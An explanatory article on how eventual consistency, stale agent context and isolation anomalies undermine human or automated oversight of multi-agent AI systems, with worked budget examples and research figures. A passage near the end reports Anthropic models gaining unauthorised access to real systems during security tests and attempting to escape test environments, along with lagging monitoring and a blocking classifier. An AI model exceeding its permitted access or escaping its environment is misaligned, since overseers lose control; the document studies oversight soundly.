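# Overseeing AI agents whose shared state is only eventually consistent

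## AI agents, their shared state and the overseer who watches it

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as editing files, querying databases, running code, calling web services or spending money. The agents in a system usually work on common material, and someone has to be responsible for what they do to it. The overseer is the person or program that reads the agents' state, judges it, and can approve, refuse, pause or revoke. Both the agents and the overseer depend on stored data, and computer systems often keep several copies of data that agree only after a delay. An overseer may therefore make the wrong decision despite sound reasoning, because the facts have changed since the overseer read the data.

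Researchers have studied such delays in distributed systems (programs that run on several machines and communicate by messages) since the 1970s. Much of their vocabulary also applies to agents, but agents add another delay, caused by how a language model retains what it has read.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model that works in a loop, planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into tool calls and adds the results to the context, the text the model receives before each step. For the report, Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026. They found companies with many agents, but none that had deliberately connected agents across several business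 functions through explicit protocols. Agents share state even without such connections, because agents that serve different employees work in the same documents, calendars and codebases, and coding tools start several workers on parts of one task. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a commercial system that coordinates up to a hundred agents on a single job.

Problems can arise with only two agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two coding agents that worked on the same application from separate directories. Each created a database migration, a file that changes the structure of a database, and numbered it 267. The second file silently replaced the first.

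### Three scopes of state

Shared state is everything that more than one agent can read or change, such as files, records, budgets and permissions. It is only part of a multi-agent system's state. In a typical system, a planner splits the user's goal into subtasks, and a program called the orchestrator hands these to worker agents, often several at once. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) sorts the state of such a system into three scopes, which differ in who can observe the state, how to undo a change, and whether the state can be reproduced after a failure.

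| Scope | What it holds | Who can observe it | How to undo a change | How to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-local | Context, tool calls, unfinished files | The agent alone | Restore a sandbox or snapshot | Files yes, context no |
| Orchestrator | Task graph, task status | The orchestrator | The orchestrator owns this state and can revert it | From its logs |
| External | Code repositories, databases, web services | Everyone | Discard it if it is only staged; otherwise compensate | Only by operations that are safe to repeat |

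An agent acts on its local state, which is not shared. If the agent crashes after weighing several edits but before writing any, the repository is intact, but there is no record of what the agent had decided, and its replacement must start the reasoning again. When an agent changes external state, for example by triggering a deployment through an outside service, other people may see the result before any later task detects a conflict. Such an action cannot simply be undone. It can only be offset by a second one, called a compensating action, as a refund offsets a payment.

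Mraz and colleagues point out that most current orchestrators track the order in which tasks run, but not the data each task reads and writes. This limits what an overseer can learn from orchestrator state, which otherwise seems the natural place to watch because one program owns and logs all of it. For example, the overseer can see from the task list that an agent has finished a purchase, but not which account balance the agent relied on.

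### Replicas and eventual consistency

External state often exists in several copies, called replicas. Operators keep replicas so that data survives a broken machine or a nearby machine can respond quickly. Ideally, all replicas of an object would always hold the same data (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015, *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems*). In practice, an update reaches one replica first and the others later.

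Bailis and Ghodsi, in *Eventual Consistency Today*, describe the simplest arrangement. A replica stores each write it receives and confirms it to the user at once. It sends the write to all the other replicas in the background, and they update their copies. If two replicas have meanwhile accepted different values for the same item, all replicas choose one by a fixed rule, often the value with the latest timestamp. In ACM Queue, Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, called the period until all replicas have the update the "inconsistency window". If nothing fails, one can calculate its maximum length from the communication delays, the load and the number of replicas.

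Eventual consistency guarantees that if writing stops, all replicas will at some point hold the same value. Viotti and Vukolić trace the definition to a 1994 paper by Terry and colleagues, though Bailis and Ghodsi quote a very similar one from 1988. In both versions the guarantee is weak because it sets no deadline and doesn't restrict what a reader may get in the meantime. Bailis and Ghodsi note that a database that always returns 42 satisfies it, even if nobody ever wrote 42. Vogels's wording rules this out by requiring that readers eventually get the last updated value, but it too leaves open what they may get before the replicas agree.

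The usual definition of eventual consistency also guarantees that replicas will agree only if writing stops, and in most systems it never does. *A Framework for Consistency Models in Distributed Systems* (2024) argues that the definition is therefore not very useful. Replicas must keep converging while updates arrive, since no implementation can detect whether the last update has come. This objection has some force for agents that write around the clock, because their overseer may never get a pause in which the replicas are guaranteed to agree.

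One reason to build on eventually consistent state is that the system can keep answering requests when its network splits into parts. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved two years later, that a system in this position must either refuse some requests or give up the guarantee that every reader gets the latest write. Many operators prefer to keep answering. Eventual consistency also allows faster replies, because a replica doesn't have to consult the others first. It can be cheaper too. According to AWS's *DynamoDB read and write operations*, an eventually consistent read from Amazon's database service uses half the capacity of a strongly consistent read, which reflects every completed write. The eventually consistent read is also the default, so developers get it unless they change the setting.

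Bailis and Ghodsi describe the choice as maximising *B* − *CR*, where *B* is the benefit of weak consistency, *C* the cost of each anomaly and *R* the rate at which anomalies occur. In their example, two people who use cash machines to withdraw from one account at the same moment may together receive more money than it held. Banks accept this because they gain more from machines that still pay out during a network failure than they lose to occasional overdrafts, and they can charge a fee afterwards.

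The rate *R* is often small. Using a prediction tool on production databases, Bailis and Ghodsi estimated that 99.9 percent of reads were consistent within 13.6 milliseconds of a write at LinkedIn and within 202 milliseconds at Yammer. They also report a measured window of up to 12 seconds in Amazon's S3 storage. These figures date from 2013 or earlier and come from ordinary web services. They suggest that a person who reads such a database will seldom notice a delay, but the same can't be assumed of an agent.

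### The old reading in the agent's context

Using one central database without replicas would not remove the problem, because every agent that reads the database makes a copy. A view is the part of the shared state, possibly out of date, that an agent or overseer has read. Lyu and colleagues describe how an agent's view goes out of date. The result of a read enters the agent's context and stays there unchanged. If the agent read the value *v*₀, it will treat *v*₀ as current, even after someone has changed the value to *v*₁, until it reads again or receives a message about the change.

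Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give this a formal definition. Let *C*ʲ be the context before step *j*, and let *oᵢ* be the result of reading a resource *R* at an earlier step *i*. Then

stale(*oᵢ*, *j*) ⇔ *oᵢ* ∈ *C*ʲ and *oᵢ* ≠ readⱼ(*R*).

In words, the old result is still in the context, but reading it again would return something different. The definition does not mention replicas. In their example, an agent reads in a shop's configuration file that free shipping starts at 100 dollars. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 dollars. When asked about a 60-dollar order, the agent answers that it does not qualify for free shipping.

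The same paper measures the effect on 40 question-answering tasks. In each task, the experimenters altered a fact in a document, let the agent read it, and then immediately restored the original. An answer counted as correct if it matched the restored document. When nobody interfered with the files, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. With the outdated reading left in the context, Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 right, GLM 5.2 got 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 24. A plain notice that the file had changed raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31. The notice helped mainly when it led the agent to open the file again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases in which it did so. The experimenters placed every change at the worst possible moment, so the scores don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary work. They are quite good evidence of the cause, because the reading and the later change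 were the only differences from the undisturbed runs.

Liu and colleagues also built a program that replaces or removes the outdated passage in the context, which returned all three models to 40 out of 40. The program does not revise summaries or plans that the agent has already drawn from the old passage. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) addresses this remaining case, which it calls stale-plan execution. The agent's memory holds the current value, but the agent carries out a plan based on the previous one.

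*S-Bus* (2026) describes a system for coordinating agents that share state. In its experiments, agents fetched only 26.1 percent of the state that influenced a step during the step itself. Most of the rest came from earlier in the conversation. An agent could take up to 15 steps, at about 5.4 seconds each, between reading state and making a write that depended on it, so its view could be about 81 seconds old. That is about 400 times the window at Yammer. For agents, then, replication delay may well add less to the lag than the time between reading and writing.

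A processor's cache is a similar arrangement. It holds a small copy of data that the processor can read quickly, and computer architects have precise rules for when a change to the original must reach the copies. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* and observe that nobody has formally defined consistency for memory that several agents share. Although better models might reread the shared state more often, Mraz and colleagues expect them to make coordination more pressing, because people will trust them with longer tasks, more parallel agents and more consequential actions.

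### The overseer as reader, judge and writer

Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agent activity visible so that the responsible people can interpret it and intervene. The overseer therefore reads the shared state, judges what it means, and writes orders.

The overseer reads databases, logs and status displays, each of which is out of date by a different amount. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for such displays. Agents send a server short status messages and regular signals called heartbeats, and the server marks an agent as unreachable when its heartbeats stop. The proposal responds to the complaint that a crashed or hung agent looks just like a slow one. It deliberately leaves out what the agents write to one another, so the display can show that an agent is working but not why it chose that work.

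The judge can be a person, a rule-based program or a language model. A program can refuse any purchase above a set amount, and Gosmar and colleagues describe "sentinel agents", which use language models to examine the messages between other agents and raise alerts. A program may decide in milliseconds, but it applies only the rules it was given. A person can weigh circumstances but takes longer, and the agents keep working in the meantime. An overseer that is itself a model keeps old readings in its context, as other agents do.

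Scattered evidence also makes judgment harder. Reid and colleagues find that the planning and exchanges behind a decision are spread over several agents' contexts and handoffs, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning. Their finding comes from analysis rather than measurement, but it follows almost directly from the three scopes, because each context belongs to one agent. A reviewer therefore has to combine several partial records to reconstruct a decision. Even a complete set of records would not reliably show why the decision was made, since a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it acts on.

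Finally, the overseer also changes the system's state by giving orders. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow or revoke access to tools, because otherwise people can approve actions but cannot meaningfully intervene. Such an order has to reach the place where an agent or tool will obey it, and it can arrive late like any other write. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* warns that permission changes are eventually consistent and that a recently revoked role may still work for a time. It gives a typical delay of around two minutes for a policy change, and several minutes to possibly hours for a change of group membership.

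### A shared limit of 100 dollars

In a hypothetical example, four agents buy supplies for one project and share a spending limit of 100 dollars. Their purchase ledger has two replicas, A and B, which exchange updates every 30 seconds. Agents 1 and 2 use replica A, and agents 3 and 4 use replica B. The overseer reads replica B and can approve purchases, pause an agent or revoke its right to spend.

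Suppose both replicas show 60 dollars spent just after an exchange. Five seconds later, agent 1 buys a software licence for 30 dollars, and replica A records it. For the next 25 seconds, replica B still shows 60, so an overseer who checks it sees 40 dollars left when only 10 remain. No machine has failed and no agent has broken a rule, and replica B will show 90 at the next exchange.

All three scopes are present here. The balance that each agent remembers is agent-local, the list of who buys what belongs to the orchestrator, and the ledger and the shops are external. If the team overspends, it needs a refund, which a shop may refuse. The reasoning that makes occasional overdrafts acceptable for a cash machine does not automatically apply, since a bank can charge its customer for an overdraft and the project may have nobody to charge.

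The delays also add up. Even if the exchange takes no time, replica B can be almost 30 seconds behind. An agent that reads it just before an exchange and then works from its context for 81 seconds, the *S-Bus* estimate, will act on a balance about 111 seconds old. So will a person who leaves a dashboard open for that long without refreshing it. The overseer's orders can be delayed too. If the overseer enters a pause at replica B, agents 1 and 2, which use replica A, may go on buying for up to 30 seconds before the order reaches their copy.

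## What an overseer can read under eventual consistency and stronger models

In the example of the 100-dollar limit, replica B showed the overseer 60 dollars of spending when the team had already spent 90. Eventual consistency allows such stale reads, and stronger consistency models restrict them in different ways. A consistency model specifies which values a read may return, given the earlier writes. Viotti and Vukolić survey more than 50 models and rank many of them by strength. A stronger model allows only behaviour that the weaker one also allows.

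Yu and colleagues distinguish when an agent's writes become visible to others from how a reader reconciles conflicting or outdated records. Consistency models govern the visibility and order of writes, but they do not help an agent that holds both an old and a new plan and follows the wrong one.

### Old values, backward steps and readers who disagree

People tend to call a view "inconsistent" when it has any of three different problems. We assume that the ledger records each purchase as a separate entry and that the total is the sum of its entries.

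The simplest fault is reading an old value, as when the overseer reads 60 from replica B after agent 1 has bought the software licence.

A later read can also return an older value. Suppose the overseer's dashboard reads 90 from replica A, loses its connection, then reads 60 from replica B. The overseer may conclude that the shop has refunded the licence, and approve spending the money on something else.

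Finally, two readers can see different values at the same moment. Agent 2 reads 90 from replica A and stops buying. The overseer reads 60 from replica B and wonders why the agent stopped with 40 dollars left.

Fixing one fault can leave the others in place. A dashboard that always reads replica B will never show an older total after a newer one, but the total it shows will still be old. If every agent read replica B too, they would all see the same old total.

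### Eventual consistency and the session guarantees

Viotti and Vukolić define the models exactly using two relations from Burckhardt's 2014 framework. Visibility links a write to each operation that can see its effect. Arbitration is a single order of all operations, which the system uses to settle conflicts. In the ledger, the licence is visible to reads at replica A immediately and to reads at replica B after the next exchange.

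Eventual consistency requires that, once any write has finished, only finitely many of the operations each reader starts afterward fail to see it. Unlike the usual wording, this version applies even if writing never stops, but it sets no upper limit on the number of operations that can miss the write. An overseer who checks replica B once a second for 25 seconds can therefore get 25 old totals without the guarantee being broken.

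The overseer can therefore see 60 dollars spent, approve a 35-dollar purchase, and bring the team's actual spending to 125 dollars. Under eventual consistency, though, no purchase stays hidden forever, so an auditor who keeps rereading the ledger will at some point see the licence.

Session guarantees strengthen eventual consistency within a session, which is the sequence of reads and writes that one person or program makes. Terry and colleagues described four of these guarantees in 1994. Each rules out one kind of confusion but leaves others possible.

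| Guarantee | What it requires | Error it rules out | Error it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | A session's reads include its own earlier writes | The overseer lowers the limit, still sees the old one and assumes the order failed | The overseer misses agent 1's licence |
| Monotonic reads | A later read includes every write that an earlier read in the session included | The total drops from 90 to 60 and the overseer infers a refund | The total stays at 60 for as long as replica B lags |
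| Monotonic writes | The system orders a session's writes as the session issued them | The overseer raises the limit to 150, then restores 100, and the ledger settles on 150 | An agent spends against the limit of 150 before the second order reaches it |
| Writes follow reads | The system orders a write after the writes its author had read | Agent 2 corrects a wrong price and the ledger settles on the wrong one | The overseer sees the wrong price until the correction arrives and refuses an affordable purchase |

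None of the four puts a limit on age. A dashboard frozen at last week's total satisfies monotonic reads perfectly.

The guarantees also end with the session, which may happen at a bad time. *Existential Consistency* (Lu, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2015) describes how Facebook normally served each user from one group of cache machines, where users could expect to see their own writes and never see an older version after a newer one. When a machine failed, or when the company moved users to balance the load, their sessions could spread over several caches and fall back to eventual consistency. *Consistency across Read-Optimized Online Stores at Facebook* (Shi, Pruett and colleagues) presents FlightTracker, a later system that gives end users read-your-writes over an eventually consistent baseline and lets applications query the latest data if they need it.

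An overseer can lose a session in more ordinary ways. Someone who switches from a laptop to a phone may start a second session, and a monitoring program that restarts loses its record of what it read. An overseer's tools should therefore store the version of the state they last read, so that the next session can reject anything older.

### Bounded staleness

Bounded staleness sets a deadline for a write to become visible, which eventual consistency does not. If a write finishes at time *t*, it must be visible to every operation that starts at *t* + Δ or later. For the ledger, Δ is 30 seconds plus the time an exchange takes.

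Under this bound, an overseer could still mistakenly approve the 35-dollar purchase 20 seconds after agent 1 bought the licence, but not five minutes after. If the team can spend at most 30 dollars in any period of length Δ, the true total at the moment of reading is at most 30 dollars above what the ledger shows, so the overseer can hold back that amount as a precaution. If the ledger shows 60 dollars, the overseer would treat the total as 90 and refuse the 35-dollar purchase.

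Some systems limit how many writes a read can miss, rather than how out of date it can be. This limit is less useful for a budget unless each purchase also has a maximum price, because a read that misses one purchase may miss $5 or $500 of spending.

A replica that has received no updates for a while can't distinguish a quiet period from a broken connection. Viotti and Vukolić describe one form of bounded staleness that handles this with a periodic beacon message. A process that stops receiving the beacon can suspect that it is missing updates, and a dashboard could use the same signal to mark its total as unreliable. If the break lasts longer than Δ, the replica must give a similar warning or refuse to answer, because it can no longer guarantee the staleness bound.

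### Causal and sequential consistency

Causal consistency constrains the order in which processes see operations, but not how soon they see them. One operation may have influenced another if the same process performed both in that order, if the effect of the first was visible to the second, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Before a process sees an operation, it must first see every operation that may have influenced it.

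Suppose agent 2 reads the licence entry, returns the licence to the shop and records a refund of 30 dollars. Under eventual consistency, the refund may reach replica B before the purchase does. The overseer would then see 60 − 30 = 30 dollars spent and believe the team had 70 left, when it had only 40. Causal consistency prevents this because agent 2 read the purchase before recording the refund. Lu and colleagues give an everyday example in which Bob replies to Alice's comment and Charlie sees the reply before the comment.

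The guarantee covers only influence that passes through the store. If agent 2 learned of the licence from a chat message and never read the ledger entry, the store has no record of the connection and may deliver the refund first. Agents often communicate by message, so this exception could matter more for them than for users of a social network.

Causal consistency also permits different readers to see unrelated events in different orders. Suppose agent 1 buys the licence for 30 dollars at replica A while agent 3 buys a chair for 35 at replica B. Both agents had read a total of 60, and neither purchase influenced the other. A reviewer at replica A sees the licence first and blames the chair for breaking the limit. A reviewer at replica B sees the chair first and blames the licence, so the two reviewers may pause different agents.

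Sequential consistency rules out this disagreement because it requires one order of all operations, the same for everyone, that keeps each process's own operations in sequence. That order need not match real time. Viotti and Vukolić note that sequential consistency guarantees ordering rather than recency. An hour after the licence purchase, an overseer who only reads may still see a total of 60, because the system can place all of that hour's reads before the purchase in the common order. A stronger model therefore doesn't necessarily give fresher answers, and eventual consistency with a 30-second bound would serve this overseer better.

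### Linearizability

Linearizability adds the requirement that the single order of operations agree with real time. Each operation must appear to take effect at one instant between its start and its response. If agent 1's purchase finished before the overseer's read began, the read must include it. If the two overlapped, the overseer may see either 60 or 90.

Linearizability is the model people usually mean by "strong consistency", and it excludes all three faults from the start of this section for reads that don't overlap a write. A lagging replica can no longer cause the overseer to approve the chair. Linearizability implies sequential consistency, which implies causal consistency, which includes all four session guarantees. Bounded staleness is not part of this chain because it limits delay without fixing an order. A model that combines a common order with a bound Δ becomes linearizability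 when Δ is zero.

Linearizability still permits an error that matters a good deal for oversight. The overseer reads 60. Two seconds later agent 1 buys the licence, and a minute after that the overseer approves the chair, bringing the total to 125. Every read was correct, but the total changed during the read-to-action gap, the time between reading the state and when an action based on that reading takes effect. No rule about what a read returns can close that gap.

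These definitions also cover only single operations on single items. An overseer who reads the ledger and then the list of permissions can get a correct answer from each, yet combine them into a state that never existed. A stronger consistency model also makes the system slower or less available.

### How often an eventually consistent store returns an old value

The definitions specify what can happen, but not how often it does. *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2012) gives a way to predict this for stores that keep *N* replicas of each item. Such a store confirms a write after *W* replicas have acknowledged it. A read waits for *R* replies and returns the newest value among them. If *R* + *W* is greater than *N*, at least one of the replicas that answer the read must have the latest write. Many operators choose smaller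 values for speed. At the time, Cassandra, a widely used database, defaulted to *N* = 3 and *R* = *W* = 1.

Assume first that the store picks replicas at random and that a write spreads no further after its confirmation. The chance that a read misses the latest write is then

*p* = C(*N* − *W*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With Cassandra's settings this is 2/3. The chance that the read also misses all of the last *k* versions is *pᵏ*, so it returns one of the last two versions with a probability of 56 percent, one of the last five with 87 percent and one of the last ten with 98 percent.

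The same reasoning gives the chance that a client's second read returns an older value than its first, except that the exponent becomes one plus the number of writes between the two reads. If the ledger were a single total stored in this way, an overseer who refreshed the display after every write would have up to a 4/9, or 44 percent, chance of seeing an older total than before. Refreshing after every fourth write would lower that limit to 13 percent. Frequent refreshing makes backward steps more likely because fewer new versions are written between readings.

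These figures are upper limits, since real stores keep sending the write to the remaining replicas. Bailis and colleagues therefore also calculate *t*-visibility, the probability that a read starting *t* seconds after a write's confirmation will return that write or a newer one. A read returns an old value when its request overtakes the write on the way to the replicas that respond first. They simulated this with message delays from two large internet companies. In one production setting, 99.9 percent of reads were current after 45.5 milliseconds with spinning disks and after 1.85 milliseconds with solid-state drives. Yammer could cut its slowest combined read and write times from 230 milliseconds to about 43 by accepting its 202-millisecond window.

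An overseer can't tell from a probability whether the total on the screen is old. Bailis and colleagues point out that knowing this at the time of the read requires strong consistency. If a detector could immediately determine whether any given value was current, one could find the current value by testing every possible value.

The store can detect a stale read shortly after returning the answer. The other *N* − *R* replicas still send their replies, and the store can compare them with what it returned. Some of the resulting warnings are false alarms under the definition of staleness, because the newer value arrived after the read. These warnings are still useful to an overseer. A person who is still deciding about a purchase wants to know that agent 1 has bought the licence, whether it did so just before the display loaded or just after.

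### How likely a reading is to be outdated when someone acts on it

The age of a reading when it arrives is only part of its age when someone acts on it. Let relevant writes, meaning those that could change the decision, arrive independently of one another at an average rate λ. The chance that none arrives during a period *T* is exp(−λ*T*). The chance that the reading is outdated by the end of that period is therefore

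*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*T*).

With one relevant write every ten minutes, the results are as follows.

| Time from reading to action | Example | Chance that the reading is outdated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | A program that reads and acts at once | 0.002% |
| 81 seconds | The upper estimate for an agent's view in *S-Bus* | 13% |
| 3 minutes | A person who considers an approval request | 26% |
| 20 minutes | A request that waits in a queue for a reviewer | 86% |

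Replication lag adds to *T*. If the overseer takes three minutes and replica B is 30 seconds behind, the chance rises from 26 to 30 percent. Replacing the eventually consistent ledger with a linearizable one would bring the chance back down to 26 percent. A faster decision would lower it further. To keep it below 1 percent at this rate of writing, the overseer would have to read, decide and act within six seconds, which few people can do.

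The number of agents matters as much as the delay. If each of the four agents makes one relevant write every ten minutes, λ is four times as high, and the three-minute decision rests on an outdated reading 70 percent of the time.

The formula assumes that writes arrive independently, but agents often work in bursts. Bursts lower the chance that a reading taken at a random moment is outdated, because many writes fall into the same few periods. But overseers read when they get approval requests, which come when agents are active and other agents are likely to be writing too. An outdated reading also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the overseer would have approved the chair at a total of 65 as readily as at 60, missing a five-dollar purchase does no harm, and that purchase should not count towards λ.

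Agents can act on outdated data because of the way they work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) contrasts them with transactions in database theory, which are assumed to hold what they have read under a lock, or in a fixed snapshot, for a limited time. An agent reads, then generates text for seconds or minutes, then writes. Nothing locks the data in the meantime, and checking it again takes significant resources. In Khan's example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to draft a flight reservation. The user then moves the trip to 21 June, but the agent books the flight for the 14th.

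Khan also ran agents on three workloads and found that they wrote results based on outdated data in 1, 35 and 100 percent of cases. Khan designed the 1 and 100 percent workloads to produce extreme rates, so the figures show that the rate depends strongly on the workload, but they don't estimate how common the problem is.

### The objection that anomalies are rare

The best evidence for treating these problems as theoretical comes from Facebook. Lu and colleagues recorded every request to one in a million items of the company's social graph for 12 days in August 2015, more than 2.7 billion requests. They looked for answers that a linearizable system could not have given. Of 937 million reads of vertices, which represent things such as users and posts, 3,628 were anomalous, or about 0.0004 percent. For edges, which represent relations such as a user's "like" of a post, the rate was 0.0007 percent.

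These rates are lower bounds. The servers' clocks were nearly always within 35 milliseconds of each other, and Lu and colleagues counted an anomaly only if a difference of that size could not explain it. Without that allowance, the rate for vertices was still only 0.00066 percent.

Of the vertex anomalies in the study, 3,399 were reads that returned an old value because they missed the most recent write, and the other 229 were disagreements among readers about the order of writes made at about the same time. Old values became more common with distance. 519 reads missed a write made through the same group of caches, 1,558 missed one from the same region, and 3,399 missed one from anywhere.

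The reasons for the low rate don't carry over well to agents. Only one in 450 operations on vertices was a write, and about three quarters of all requests went to vertices that nobody changed that day. Users also mostly read from the group of caches that had handled recent writes to the same item. Anomalies accumulated where people often wrote and read the same thing, and "likes" alone accounted for about 60 percent of the anomalies on edges. A shared budget that four agents keep reading and updating is much more like a popular post than an average vertex.

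More importantly, Facebook's figure covers only the moment the database returns a value, not any changes made while the reader is thinking. A web page usually displays the value within a fraction of a second and no further action depends on it, but an agent or reviewer may still be relying on it minutes later. Both the Facebook rate and the 26 percent can therefore be right for the same database.

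The objection does hold where the state seldom changes. If the list of permitted shops changes once a week, even a 20-minute review has only a 0.2 percent chance of using an outdated list. It therefore makes sense to measure λ separately for each kind of state, and to worry about budgets and task lists before the list of permitted shops.

Some consistency models are harder to check than others. Lu and colleagues could test linearizability on a sample of items because a system is linearizable whenever each of its items is. Causal and sequential consistency lack this property, so fully testing them requires the requests to all items. From their sample, Lu and colleagues could only infer that causal consistency would have prevented anomalies in between 0.00006 and 0.00039 percent of vertex requests. An auditor who inspects a few records from an agent team has the same limitation.

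### How far monitoring lags at one AI developer

Review of AI agents can come much later than three minutes. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after several incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company writes that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. An overseer who relies on later review can only respond to the consequences of actions that have already taken effect.

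Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports an incident from January 2026 that the company identified only in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it. The records existed but nobody had looked at the right ones, so replication did not cause the delay. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of these for closer review by its model Claude, and Anthropic found no further cases as severe.

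Anthropic has since added a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious ones, to its high-risk tests. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This makes the gap very short for escape attempts, which can be recognised mainly from what the agent itself is doing. To judge whether a purchase fits a shared budget, a classifier would need a current reading of the ledger as well as the agent's action, because the answer depends on what other agents have done in the meantime.

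### Stale views in Kubernetes controllers

Kubernetes provides a test of these ideas. People have used it for years to run programs on clusters of machines. Its controllers are programs that compare the cluster's state with the state its operators want, and act to remove any difference. Like automated overseers, they read shared state and give orders. They usually read from a cached copy, which an API server updates with changes from the central database. A large cluster has several API servers, and some may be behind others.

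*Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents Sieve, a tool that deliberately disturbs a controller's view. It can make a controller miss an intermediate state, interrupt it halfway through a series of changes, or restart it and connect it to an API server that lags behind. Sieve then compares how the cluster develops with and without the disturbance. It found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, whose consequences included lost data and security weaknesses. Developers had confirmed 35 of the bugs by publication.

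A restart is the clearest example of a value going backwards. A controller sees that someone has deleted a database and created a new one under the same name. It then restarts, connects to a lagging server and sees the old deletion request again. If it identifies the database only by name, it may now delete the new one's storage. The controller's rule and its first reading were both sound, but the restart ended its session and with it any protection against reading older states. Sieve provokes such situations deliberately, so the 46 bugs are evidence that controllers can fail in this way but little evidence of how often they do.

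Kubernetes has since made up-to-date data easier to get. As of version 1.31, released in August 2024, an API server handling a request for such data gets the latest version number from the central database, waits until its own cache has caught up, and answers from the cache. Previously, it had to fetch the requested data from the database, which used much more computing resources. A controller can still get an old state if it requests any available version or reads the copy in its own memory, as controllers routinely do.

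### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Some confusing readings have causes other than delay. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began returning errors for many of them. According to the company, a change to database permissions had caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query produced a configuration file for detecting bots, and the duplicates made the file too large for Cloudflare's software to load.

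The system generated a new file every five minutes. At first only part of the database cluster had the new permissions, so the file was good or bad depending on where the query ran. Cloudflare's machines failed, recovered and failed again. Its engineers did not expect an internal error to behave like this, so they suspected a large attack. The company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence and strengthened their suspicion.

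The machines received the newest file each time, but that file was sometimes wrong. The cause was divergent configuration, not replication lag, although to the engineers it looked much like a dashboard alternating between a current and a lagging replica. Even a linearizable store would have delivered the same alternating files, in order. It would probably have helped to display the error rate beside the version of the file in use and the part of the database that produced it.

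## Isolation anomalies in what an overseer reads

An overseer who checks a team's budget will usually read several records, such as a list of purchases, a few balances and a table of spending permissions. Even if each read is linearizable, the agents may change some of these records while the overseer is still reading others, so the values may never all have been true at once.

Isolation anomalies are a separate problem from replication lag. A replica consistency model governs copies of one record, while isolation governs what concurrent tasks that touch several records can see of each other's work. Isolation can therefore fail even in a database that keeps only one copy of everything. *Seeing is Believing* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2016) defines both as limits on the states of a store that an application may observe, but they need different remedies. A faster link between replicas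 A and B shortens the lag but doesn't stop an agent from changing the second record while the overseer is reading the first.

To keep the two problems apart, suppose the team's ledger now sits in one linearizable database without replicas. The team hasn't spent any of its 100 dollars yet. It has 50 dollars in pot *x*, for software, and 50 dollars in pot *y*, for equipment.

### Histories, the precedence graph and serializability

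Databases group reads and writes into transactions. A transaction ends either with a commit, which makes its writes permanent, or with an abort, which undoes them. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) lists the steps of concurrent transactions in a single sequence called a history. Here r1[x=50] means that transaction 1 reads 50 from *x*, w1[x=10] means that it writes 10 to *x*, c1 means that it commits, and a1 means that it aborts. In the histories below, transaction 1 is an agent's task and transaction 2 is the overseer's reading.

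Suppose an agent moves 40 dollars from software to equipment while the overseer adds up the pots:

r2[x=50] r1[x=50] w1[x=10] r1[y=50] w1[y=90] c1 r2[y=90] c2

The overseer gets 50 + 90 = 140 dollars. The team had 100 before the transfer and 100 after it.

The precedence graph, which Berenson and colleagues call the dependency graph, shows what went wrong. Two steps conflict if they belong to different transactions, touch the same item and include at least one write. The graph has a node for each committed transaction, and an arrow from one transaction to another if a step of the first conflicts with a later step of the second. Here the overseer read *x* before the agent changed it, so an arrow runs from transaction 2 to transaction 1. The overseer read *y* after the agent changed it, so another arrow runs from 1 to 2. To satisfy both arrows, the overseer's reading would have to come both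 before and after the transfer.

A history is serializable if it has the same graph as some history in which the transactions run one at a time. Such a history exists exactly when the graph has no cycle, because one can then run the transactions in an order where every arrow points forward. An isolation anomaly is a result, like the total of 140, that could not have come from running the transactions one at a time in any order.

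Like sequential consistency, serializability doesn't guarantee that a reading is recent, because the order may place a late reading first. Strict serializability rules this out by requiring that if one transaction finished before another began, it also comes first in the order.

### Dirty reads, non-repeatable reads, phantoms and read skew

In a dirty read, the overseer reads a value that its author has not committed:

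w1[x=10] r2[x=10] a1 c2

An agent starts to record the purchase of a 40-dollar licence from a shared pot of 50 dollars, which lowers the recorded balance to 10. The shop declines the card, and the database restores the balance to 50. The overseer read the balance before it was restored and therefore refuses another agent's request for 30 dollars, although the money was there throughout.

*Weak Consistency* (Adya, 1999) calls this an aborted read and distinguishes it from an intermediate read, in which the overseer reads a value that the agent overwrites before committing. If an agent enters 400 dollars for the licence and corrects it to 40 in the same transaction, an overseer who reads the first figure may pause the agent for an overspend that never took effect.

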